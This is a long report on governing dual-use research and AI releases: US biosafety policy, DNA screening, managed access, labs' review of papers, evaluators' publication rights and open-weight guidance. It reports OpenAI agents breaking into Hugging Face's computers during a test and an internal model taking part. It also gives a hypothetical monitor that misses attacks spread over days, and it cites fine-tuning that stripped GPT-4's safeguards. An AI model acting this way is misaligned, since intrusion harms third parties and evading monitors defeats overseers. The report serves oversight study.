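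In late 2026 the policy was in force, but much of the new system was still missing, apparently including the procedures for approving borderline work. The government had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the independent review body. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to give institutions guidance, although another passage of the policy allows them 180. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept every project that the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until NIH's own requirements were ready. On 24 November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed those projects as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

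### Whom the policy binds, and whether anyone can stop a paper

| Who | What the July 2026 policy asks of them | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who has or seeks federal life-science money | State in writing whether the project could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and keep to any agreed limits on sharing information | Loss of the money, and up to five years without more |
| Institution that receives such money | Assess all its life-science research, including work that others pay for, and report risky private projects each year | The same |
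| Institution with no federal funding | Adopt equivalent checks (advice only) | Possible trouble with later applications |
| Journal | Consider a stricter review than ordinary peer review (advice only) | Nothing |

The policy also connects these duties to the federal law against false claims for payment, so a researcher who lies about a project could face penalties beyond losing a grant. But the policy doesn't cover companies that fund their own research and don't seek federal money. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote that it needs new legislation to stop dangerous research everywhere, and it has asked a working group to look into privately funded work.

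The policy influences publication when a researcher applies for funding, but no clause lets an official forbid a paper. A project that needs independent review must have a plan for reducing its risks. The plan can include ways of managing information, such as telling journals about the work before submitting a manuscript. Once the funder makes these measures a condition of the grant, a researcher who ignores them can lose the grant. Institutions must also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy does not say who settles disagreements about what that covers.

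The policy mentions information hazards, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among the harms that can count against a project. Reviewers can therefore consider what would happen if the results became known, as well as whether a virus might escape from the laboratory. However, this applies only to the experiments the policy covers, which leaves out most AI models.

Editors are still free to decide whether to ask authors to declare research of this kind. If they ask, federally funded authors must describe the precautions they took and state whether their institution reviewed the work. The government's power over journals has changed very little since December 2011, when the NSABB could only recommend that *Science* and *Nature* leave out details.

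Export controls still apply, although they largely exempt basic research that scientists intend to publish. A 1985 presidential directive makes classification the government's normal way to restrict federally funded basic research. Classification can prevent a paper from being published, but it is poorly suited to a model that a university group has already put online.

The policy controls who takes part in research much more tightly than who receives the results. Suppose a university group with an NIH grant trains a protein-design model and publishes the weights. The policy does not prohibit this. If the group then applies for funding to make the model's most worrying designs, it has to declare the risk, assess it with a panel at its university and possibly wait for the independent body. If the group had trained the model with a partner laboratory in a country of concern, the funding ban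 could have applied from the start. But that laboratory can download the weights once they are online.

The policy would not have changed much in the earlier cases. The toxic molecules generated in 2022 were mostly synthetic chemicals, while the policy covers living agents and the toxins they produce. Microsoft paid for its own research and ran the tests on computers. Some of Evo 2's developers were at universities with federal grants, but building the model was also computational. All three teams were more cautious than the policy would have required.

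### What protein designers promised in 2024

Two months before the May 2024 policy, more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI signed a set of voluntary commitments. They had begun discussing the commitments at a University of Washington meeting the previous autumn. They promised to work for the benefit of society and to avoid research likely to cause overall harm. Their most concrete promise was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to help improve the screening.

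The signatories did not promise to withhold models. They reasoned that a protein on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, so the best place for a check is the point where a design becomes a physical substance. This position suits them, since it lets them keep publishing and puts most of the burden on DNA suppliers. The argument is still reasonable, because suppliers can refuse orders even after a paper has been published and can't be recalled.

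The United States has made the protein designers' voluntary commitment a condition of federal funding, including for chemists and doctors. On 13 November 2026, NIH issued guidance for a new national policy on screening DNA orders. According to Harvard Medical School, by 13 July 2027 federally funded recipients must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the policy, and by 11 October 2027 the same will apply to equipment for making them. Older NIH requirements apply until then. Officials didn't necessarily take the idea from the protein designers, since DNA suppliers had already screened orders for years.

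AI companies want the government to go further. Nextgov reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. They warned that a lack of knowledge has kept most would-be attackers from biological weapons, and that AI could weaken this barrier. A law would also cover private buyers, which NIH cannot do. It would cost the AI companies very little, so they have a reason to recommend it ahead of limits on their own models.

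Microsoft's discovery is evidence both for and against this approach. Publication helped suppliers only because they had screening they could fix, so screening gives researchers someone to report problems to. But the flaw went unnoticed until a team happened to look for it, and it came from the same kind of design tool that the signatories want to keep publishing. If screening is to be the main safeguard, someone has to keep testing it as the tools improve.

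### Managed access to models and data

People who find that too risky have proposed limits on the tools themselves. In biology, structured access is usually called managed access. A developer or data archive checks who is asking and why, and gives more dangerous material to fewer people. IBBIS does this for the files behind one paper, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would apply managed access across the field.

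The first step is to decide which biological AI models are dangerous enough to restrict. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) draw on decades of experience with dual-use biology to argue that tests should concentrate on abilities that could lead to very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. They want developers to run these tests before deployment, while precautions are still possible. Most biological models would presumably pass without restrictions. Their proposal is much narrower than a rule for every model trained on biological data, so it is easier to defend to scientists.

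The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that also works on biological threats, has proposed managed access for biological AI tools. Developers would set access according to each tool's risk, from free download to use by verified people only. The proposal is voluntary, but if Evo 2's developers had followed it, it would have changed the model's release more than any American policy has.

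In *Science* in early 2026, researchers including Pannu and Bloomfield suggested sorting biological datasets into levels modeled on biosafety levels, with stricter controls at each higher level. Most data would stay open, and the controls would apply to a small class that could give a model the most dangerous capabilities. The Partnership on AI had already recommended something similar for AI papers, also based on biosafety levels.

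Controls on data could partly make up for the limits of filtering. The developers of an open-weight model can leave data out of training, but they can't prevent others from training the model on it later. If the most sensitive new data never becomes public, fewer people can do this. But data already in public archives will stay there, so the controls can only slow the growth of the problem.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, makes separate recommendations for biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening, and distinguishes all three from the risks of general-purpose models. This separation is useful because different people control access in each area. An archive decides who receives data, a developer decides who receives model weights, and a supplier decides who receives DNA. The July 2026 policy puts no conditions on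 any of them, except where a federally funded project brings in its own.

NIH already uses managed access to protect the privacy of research participants. It requires some human genetic data to be kept in controlled archives, where scientists must apply to use it, and in December 2025 it proposed wider rules for participants' data. Such an archive could also handle dangerous data about pathogens, since it already checks applicants' identities and intended uses, but it would need different experts to judge the requests.

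NIH also pushes grant holders towards openness. Since July 2025 they have had to deposit every newly accepted paper in a public archive, where anyone can read it from the official publication date, and they have to report on how they share their data. A scientist with a dangerous result may therefore have a risk plan that limits sharing while NIH expects them to share. The open-access rule applies to the accepted manuscript, so researchers have to remove anything sensitive before a journal accepts it. Microsoft's method would fit that rule, because the paper is public and the restricted files are separate.

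### The case for openness

The people who urged Microsoft to publish everything wanted others to be able to reproduce the work. Reproducibility matters for safety as well as science in this field, because suppliers and governments rely on claims that screening works. The more scientists who can test those claims, the sooner someone will notice the next gap. IBBIS allows such tests only by people who apply, qualify and sign a secrecy agreement, which limits what they can tell everyone else.

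Open models also help laboratories that cannot train their own. A group that studies a neglected disease can adapt Evo 2 to its needs without asking permission or sending unpublished data to another organisation's computers. Managed access would tend to favour scientists at well-known institutions, whose identity and purpose are easy to check. A student in a country with few biosecurity experts could have a good reason to use a tool but nobody to vouch for them.

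The same U.S. government policy that imposes many restrictions also supports open publication, stressing the importance of sharing the knowledge, products and results of life-science research. Many protein designers would add that turning a design into a weapon takes much more work. This argument is persuasive for most tools today, but it depends on laboratory work remaining difficult and on suppliers refusing dangerous orders. It is weakest for data and models that would help the few people who already have the laboratory skills, the group that Shevlane and Dafoe worried about most.

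In May 2024 *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Users could run it only through a website with a daily limit. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter objecting that they could neither check the paper nor build on it. *Nature* replied in an editorial that it sometimes makes exceptions to its rules on code, and mentioned biosecurity as one possible reason. Many of the critics suspected a commercial reason instead, since Isomorphic Labs develops drugs.

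In November 2024, DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 and offered the weights to academics who applied for them. By then, Baidu, ByteDance and the American start-up Chai Discovery had announced similar models.

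## Review of research papers inside AI companies

The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 knew that DeepMind had withheld the code because the paper was published without it. But when a company changes or stops a paper before submission, outsiders usually learn of it only if an employee talks to a journalist. That employee may have a grievance, and companies seldom discuss individual papers, so it helps to separate allegations from confirmed facts.

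### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020, Google added a review for sensitive topics to its existing checks of researchers' papers for trade secrets and similar problems. Reuters described the new review that December, based on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews with staff. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public-relations teams before they studied subjects such as bias in Google's own services, facial analysis, or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The Partnership on AI recommended early review a few months later, but to look for harm to society, while Google's reviewers also had to protect the company's image.

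Reuters found that Google had asked researchers on at least three papers not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers writing about content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from real challenges. The researchers removed all references to Google's products. Google declined to comment, but the documents are strong evidence that it had such a policy.

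The best-known dispute of that year involved Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. She had written a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others about the dangers of ever-larger language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from training text. After the paper was submitted to a conference, Google told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange to leave if Google did not tell her. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

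Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave his reasons in an email he made public. He wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that reviewers often approved papers at short notice and normally checked for confidential material rather than missing research.

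Unusually, outsiders can read the disputed paper, which was published in March 2021. It contains no recipe for an attack and relies mainly on published research, so neither safety nor trade secrecy explains Google's request very well. Dean may have been right that references were missing, but its authors could have added them, and the conference's own reviewers accepted the paper. Google seems more likely to have wanted to protect a technology it was building into its products, though nobody has proved this. In February 2021 Reuters reported that Google's research managers had promised staff a clearer procedure, including a questionnaire to assess each project's risk.

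### DeepMind's delays and OpenAI's economists

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and that authors often had to persuade several colleagues before a paper could be published. According to t3n's *Weniger Transparenz bei Deepmind*, a German summary of the story, the aim was to keep an advantage over competitors such as OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

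One employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper that compared Gemini, Google's language model, unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The same employee said it had also stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT, because publication might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the affected developer time to fix the flaws. DeepMind officially said it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. It therefore confirmed a change of policy, but not the six months or the two blocked papers.

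A six-month delay is at least temporary, but it protects only the company's lead, unlike the wait before researchers publish a software flaw. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told t3n's readers that the decision ended an era of openness. She also thought smaller European groups could set themselves apart by staying open.

In December 2025 Wired reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had resigned amid complaints that the company had become reluctant to publish unfavourable findings, setting aside work on job losses and favouring work on productivity gains. In 2023, however, OpenAI had published an influential study of the occupations most exposed to AI. One of the researchers who resigned, Tom Cunningham, left in September. According to Wired, he described in his farewell message a tension between rigorous analysis and acting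 as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". KultureGeek, a French site that retold the story at third hand, gave a somewhat stronger version, in which he compared the team to a propaganda tool.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company was more than a research laboratory and had to take responsibility for the effects of AI. A spokesperson said that the team did rigorous work, including on possible disruption. The strategy officer's answer leaves open the possibility that OpenAI withheld research, since a company that feels responsible for the consequences may want a solution ready before it announces a problem. The resignation and the message are well documented, but KultureGeek does not identify any study that OpenAI held back. If there was one, safety would be a poor reason for withholding it, because a forecast of unemployment doesn't help anyone commit a crime.

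### The report on the Hugging Face incident

An outside evaluator does not work for the company, so they should find it easier to publish bad news. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to study what the agents had done.

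*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in some detail. The three researchers were free to report the general scope and conditions of their work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The researchers paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed part of a name that one agent had given itself, for the same reason. The first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions.

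OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They stood by their findings and, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*, said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But the statement on the first page covers only redactions. An editor can make a sentence less alarming without removing any facts, and readers can't tell whether this happened because they have only the final version.

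A company can have some effect on a report without having a veto over it. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting anyone in after the next serious incident. They admit in a footnote that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, made the same point to Reuters about evaluators in general, who know that their privileged access involves a trade-off.

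OpenAI also decided what the researchers would study. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period studied as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues explain that OpenAI had set the start at 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The assignment did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned repairs. A report can miss failures outside its assigned scope even if the company censors nothing.

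In OpenAI's favour, a planned two-day visit grew to six days, and the company supplied a fuller set of transcripts after the researchers pointed out gaps. The researchers took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also published much that embarrassed OpenAI, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack, so the company probably did not remove everything it disliked.

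### What the researchers' open letter demands

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. Over 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. The number of signatories later passed 200 and includes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate. They set five conditions:

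1. Evaluators have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
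4. Companies don't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and funding continues in such cases.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to the data of customers and other third parties.

The third condition still allows redaction to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The signatories want the redaction process to be limited in time. As worded, this limit would stop a company from arguing over a text for months, but it wouldn't require the company to ever restore deleted passages.

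Evaluators had already worked under terms that met part of these demands. In May 2026, METR published a report on the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approved which non-public evidence the report could include but had no editorial control over it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim the right to remove

In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two main sources, both unnamed, said that both companies had wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having an employee observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

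Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that lets a laboratory bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without consent. Neither company denies having some control, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much the companies sought.

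A few days later Anthropic published a system with three levels of access for outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators on the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the second level see more and can publish without approval. METR is on the third level, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions on the upper two levels but cannot veto METR's findings.

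SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the first level, although it had already published a trial review of an earlier Anthropic report. It is now reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic will consider giving it more rights afterwards, and that prospect gives an evaluator a reason to be agreeable. Safety is a good reason to check a text on that subject before publication, but Anthropic justifies the approval rule by saying that the relationship is new, not that the subject is dangerous.

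OpenAI published its terms in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors who would work inside the company. OpenAI presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under a voluntary White House accord. Reuters notes that the accord did not specify how such reviews should work.

| Evaluator and company | What the company can remove or block | What the evaluator can still tell the public |
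|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | Whether important redactions remain unexplained |
| First level at Anthropic | The whole report, by refusing approval | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined passages | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
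| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How redactions affect the conclusions |

The ban on results about internal-only models could keep a lot from the public. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will study at least one such model during their six weeks at the company. Wijk and colleagues were able to report that an internal model had taken part in the Hugging Face incident, but Transluce would have to leave a similar discovery out of its public report. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version.

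*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a different restriction from Apollo's announcement. If an employee tells Apollo that a test was skipped, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but also gives it a say over the kind of evidence that would be hardest to find in documents.

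Apollo will talk mainly to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and in many cases OpenAI also has the right to approve the members of evaluators' teams. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises both arrangements as falling short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that evaluators can ask to speak to others.

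Employees may be reluctant to speak to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Although the reason is unconfirmed, a colleague who read both accounts could reasonably decide to say nothing to an evaluator.

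By early December Apollo was complaining about its access. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the full agreement. They know about the dispute because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work in public, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential.

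### One paragraph and three reasons to cut it

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a monitor, a program that checks its AI agents for forbidden actions, and an evaluator finds that it misses 40 out of 100 test attacks when an agent spreads the attack over several days. The security team wants to cut the paragraph reporting this because an attacker could copy the method. The lawyers object that competitors would learn how the monitor works, and the press office expects customers to be alarmed. All three are correct, and the company needs to give only one reason for the cut. There may be no single true reason, since each department would have cut the paragraph on its own.

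Reuters' sources describe the same overlap in real negotiations, where information that a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. Outsiders learn very little from a blank space labeled "intellectual property".

The three reasons lead to different behaviour, however. A company that fears attackers would give the finding to whoever can repair the monitor, then publish it after the repair. One that fears competitors could let the evaluator publish "40 out of 100" but leave out how the monitor works. One that fears bad publicity would object to the number, but would have allowed it if the monitor had missed only two attacks. A company that advertises its monitor's success rate when it is high can't convincingly call a low rate a trade secret. Outsiders can sometimes make this comparison because companies publish so many favourable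 results.

### Five remedies

**Published criteria.** Google's researchers had a list of sensitive topics, but the public learned of it from Reuters. The open letter sets out permitted grounds for redaction, and OpenAI has agreed not to remove Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable. On its own, such a rule stops only a company that admits this is its reason, because a company could also cite security or intellectual property to remove a paragraph about its monitor. Criteria would work better if they separated results from mechanisms, so that a company could withhold how its monitor works but not how often it fails.

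A company's reason for withholding a passage is useful only if it is specific enough that it could be proved wrong. Citing "intellectual property", for example, does not explain how a competitor would profit from part of an agent's invented name, whereas an expert could examine the claim that "this figure reveals how much computing power we used". Sometimes a precise explanation would give away the secret. In those cases, the company could give the full explanation to someone who has seen the passage and a general one to everyone else.

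**Time limits** fit security concerns best. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September give laboratories time to fix problems before evaluators publish. This resembles coordinated disclosure of software flaws. But a company worried about its reputation also gains from delay, since in six months it may have replaced the model and few people will care. Announcing immediately that a serious finding exists, and when the details will follow, can reduce that advantage. The withheld passage should also return to the paper automatically on that date unless the company gives a new reason to withhold it.

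Disclosing company edits is the only remedy that deals with changes of tone. Evaluators could publish a company's comments beside their replies, as some scientific journals do with peer review, and mark the place and length of each cut. This would take little effort and might make companies more careful about what they request. For employees' papers, the Partnership on AI suggests that authors report their employer's changes. A conference could enforce this by adding the question to its checklist and requiring an answer before it accepts a paper. However, some employees would be afraid to answer honestly, and the checklist would not cover papers that the company blocked before submission.

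A third-party arbiter can read the complete text and judge whether the cuts were justified, as METR has done for Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage. It assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic had given publicly. For another Anthropic report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) mentions five passages that its reviewers had seen and the public had not. This is the most direct way to address the problem that readers can't see what was removed, because someone without a stake in the company's reputation has seen it.

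METR could give an opinion on the cuts but could not reverse them. Transluce can take a dispute with OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the foundation's board committee. That committee may have real influence over OpenAI, but it is part of the organisation under review. An arbiter with the power to restore a passage would need a contract that binds the company before anyone knows the findings.

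The arbiter would also need a separate source of money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the evaluation groups share board members, former AI-company staff and a small set of donors concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. These ties don't show that any finding is wrong, and some of the groups refuse payment from the companies they assess. But an arbiter drawn from the same circle might share the evaluators' assumptions, just as a company committee shares its employer's. A levy on all large AI developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would avoid both problems, though collecting it would probably require a law.

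## Publishing model weights: industry advice and US guidance

In February 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA only with approved researchers, much as OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four partners. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Applicants had to accept a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a file-sharing method in which people who download a file also pass it on to others. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not remove those on people's own computers.

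Nobody can recall leaked weights, and anyone who has them can train away the safeguards. NTIA's 2024 report on open weights cites press coverage of the LLaMA leak. It also cites a study in which researchers led by Qiusi Zhan removed GPT-4's safeguards using OpenAI's own retraining service and as few as 340 examples. OpenAI could respond by screening customers' uploads or closing accounts, but Meta could do neither for LLaMA because people retrained it on their own machines.

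Despite the leak, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, five months after LLaMA and let almost anyone use them.

### The Partnership on AI's grid

The Partnership on AI published advice on such decisions on 24 October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. It is for companies that provide foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. The Partnership said it developed the advice with academics, civil-society groups and experts from companies including Meta and Microsoft, and it asked the public for comments (Partnership on AI, 2023).

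The Partnership on AI's *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023) contains 22 guidelines, each with baseline and recommended practices. A developer selects a type of model and a type of release on a website, which then lists the guidelines for that combination. The types of model range from narrow, single-purpose tools through general-purpose models to frontier models, and there are four types of release.

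| Type of release | Who gets the model | What the Partnership advises |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone can download the weights | For a frontier model, start with a staged or restricted release instead |
| Restricted | People use it through a hosted service or under other conditions | For a frontier model, take extensive safety measures |
| Closed | The developer builds it into its own products | For a frontier model, still look for new risks |
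| Research | The developer shares it to demonstrate a technique or idea | Lighter safeguards than for a product with millions of users |

The guidelines recommend that developers look for new risks during research, get outsiders to evaluate the model, monitor it in use, report incidents and plan how to withdraw it. A developer can hardly withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

LLaMA would have counted as a research release, but within about a week it was in effect an open release. Treating research releases more lightly is reasonable for a small demonstration, but for a powerful model it is reasonable only if the recipients don't share the weights.

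When the blogger Boucher selected a frontier model and open access on the site, it recommended that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they were confident in their risk management. He took this as a polite way of telling them not to release such models openly. But "initially" leaves room for open release later, once the developer decides it is confident enough.

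Partnership on AI changed its guidance in 2024. Public comments had pointed out that once people can download and adapt a model, the original developer is no longer solely responsible for its safety. *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that the organisation therefore wrote more advice specifically for open models. It now wanted responsibility shared along what it calls the value chain, which includes the websites that host weights and the companies that adapt models or build applications on them. By November 2024 it had also published ready-made versions of the guidance for frontier models with restricted release, frontier models in closed use, and general-purpose models with open release, but not for frontier models with open release. Its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page lists no publications after that month.

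The guidance did not bind the companies that had helped with it. Meta announced Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, in July 2024 and published the weights the same day. Meta described that version as the first open model at the frontier, so by its own account it skipped the restricted stage that the Partnership recommended. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the guidance in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which brings it to officials' attention but does not oblige anyone to use it.

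### Why the Commerce Department chose to monitor

Six days after the Partnership published its guidance, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to study open weights. NTIA, the department's advisory agency, received 332 comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) on 30 July. The agency chose to monitor open models while preparing to act, rather than restrict the publication of weights or simply accept or promote openness.

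NTIA rejected restrictions mainly because it had too little evidence about marginal risk. A ban would also have made that evidence harder to collect. Open weights let smaller organisations take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and allow people to use a model without sending their data to another company. NTIA also doubted that restrictions would work unless other countries adopted similar ones.

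NTIA also saw reasons against unconditional openness. If a future model could help people make biological weapons or attack computers, open weights would give that help to anyone from foreign governments to amateurs. NTIA therefore wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some future models and to build the expertise to know when to do so. It wrote that the government at the time lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond effectively to them.

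Its most useful idea is the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Officials can test closed models to see what open ones will probably be able to do later. If they find a dangerous ability, they have to act within that interval, before an open model makes it permanently available.

NTIA also wanted agencies to set thresholds in advance for each kind of harm. An appendix gives an example about weapons, with two indicators: how much training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get.

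- If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.
- If it would take a specialised doctorate and the supplier is heavily regulated, the government need do nothing.
- If an average person could do it even though the supplier is heavily regulated, the template leaves only one option, which is to restrict the models.

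The example shows why different responses to the same model can be justified. If suppliers face tighter rules, it may be safe to leave the weights unrestricted. But NTIA presented the grid only as a template and left specialists in other agencies to set the actual thresholds.

A threshold based on model size would soon be out of date, though it would be simpler. Biden's order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters. NTIA noted that an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperformed a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. Some tools for designing biological molecules are even smaller.

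Restrictions could range from allowing only hosted access to forbidding any release. NTIA thought the government should consider them only when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits.

### NIST's draft on misuse

NTIA's report was about what the government should do. Meanwhile, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, was writing voluntary advice for developers. It published a first draft of this advice, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the following January. The second draft covers deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security and sets seven objectives, each with some bearing on release.

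1. **Identify the risk.** Before training a model, the developer works out who might misuse it and how, and compares it with the tools those people already have.
2. **Plan.** The developer decides which tests and safeguards a release will need, and what to do if they turn out to be inadequate.
3. **Protect the model.** If safety depends on keeping the model confidential, the developer builds it only after dealing with the risk of theft.
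4. **Measure.** Testers try to misuse the model with each level of access an attacker might have, from a hosted service to the weights themselves.
5. **Reduce the risk before release.** If the remaining risk is too high, the developer delays the release or limits it. It also leaves a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning how to misuse the model.
6. **Monitor.** The developer watches for misuse on hosting sites and other channels, and plans for cases in which it can no longer reduce access.
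7. **Disclose.** The developer regularly publishes its tests, safeguards and reasons for release decisions, but not details that would help attackers.

The fourth and fifth objectives are the most demanding for an open-weight developer. A safeguard that works in a hosted service offers little protection if testers with the weights can remove it in an afternoon, so the developer must assess the model without it. The third objective applies to the LLaMA case because Meta relied on confidentiality among many people it could not supervise.

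In an appendix, NIST suggests offering a model through a hosted service before publishing its weights, so the developer can learn about its effects while still able to withdraw it. A developer can also start with a small audience, such as security specialists who fix the flaws a model finds, and then widen access. The Partnership on AI gives similar advice for frontier models, and OpenAI had tried a version of this staged release with GPT-2. Staged release was in NIST's draft guidance by 2025, though NIST does not credit either organization for the idea.

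The second draft paid more attention to open models than the first. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency received comments from more than 70 experts and responded by putting more weight on marginal risk, adapting the advice to open models, and adding steps for hosting sites and other companies. The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta that supports open AI, claims that NIST adopted many of its recommendations, and the changes NIST lists are ones that such a group would want.

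NIST has never finished AI 800-1. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and a year later NIST still listed both versions as current drafts. In slides for its advisory committee on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) described three newer documents in the same series, AI 800-2 to AI 800-4, without mentioning AI 800-1. However, ExecutiveGov reports that NIST planned to draw on the draft for new advice on securing AI systems. Developers can still use the draft, but they shouldn't describe it as an official standard.

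### After the change of administration

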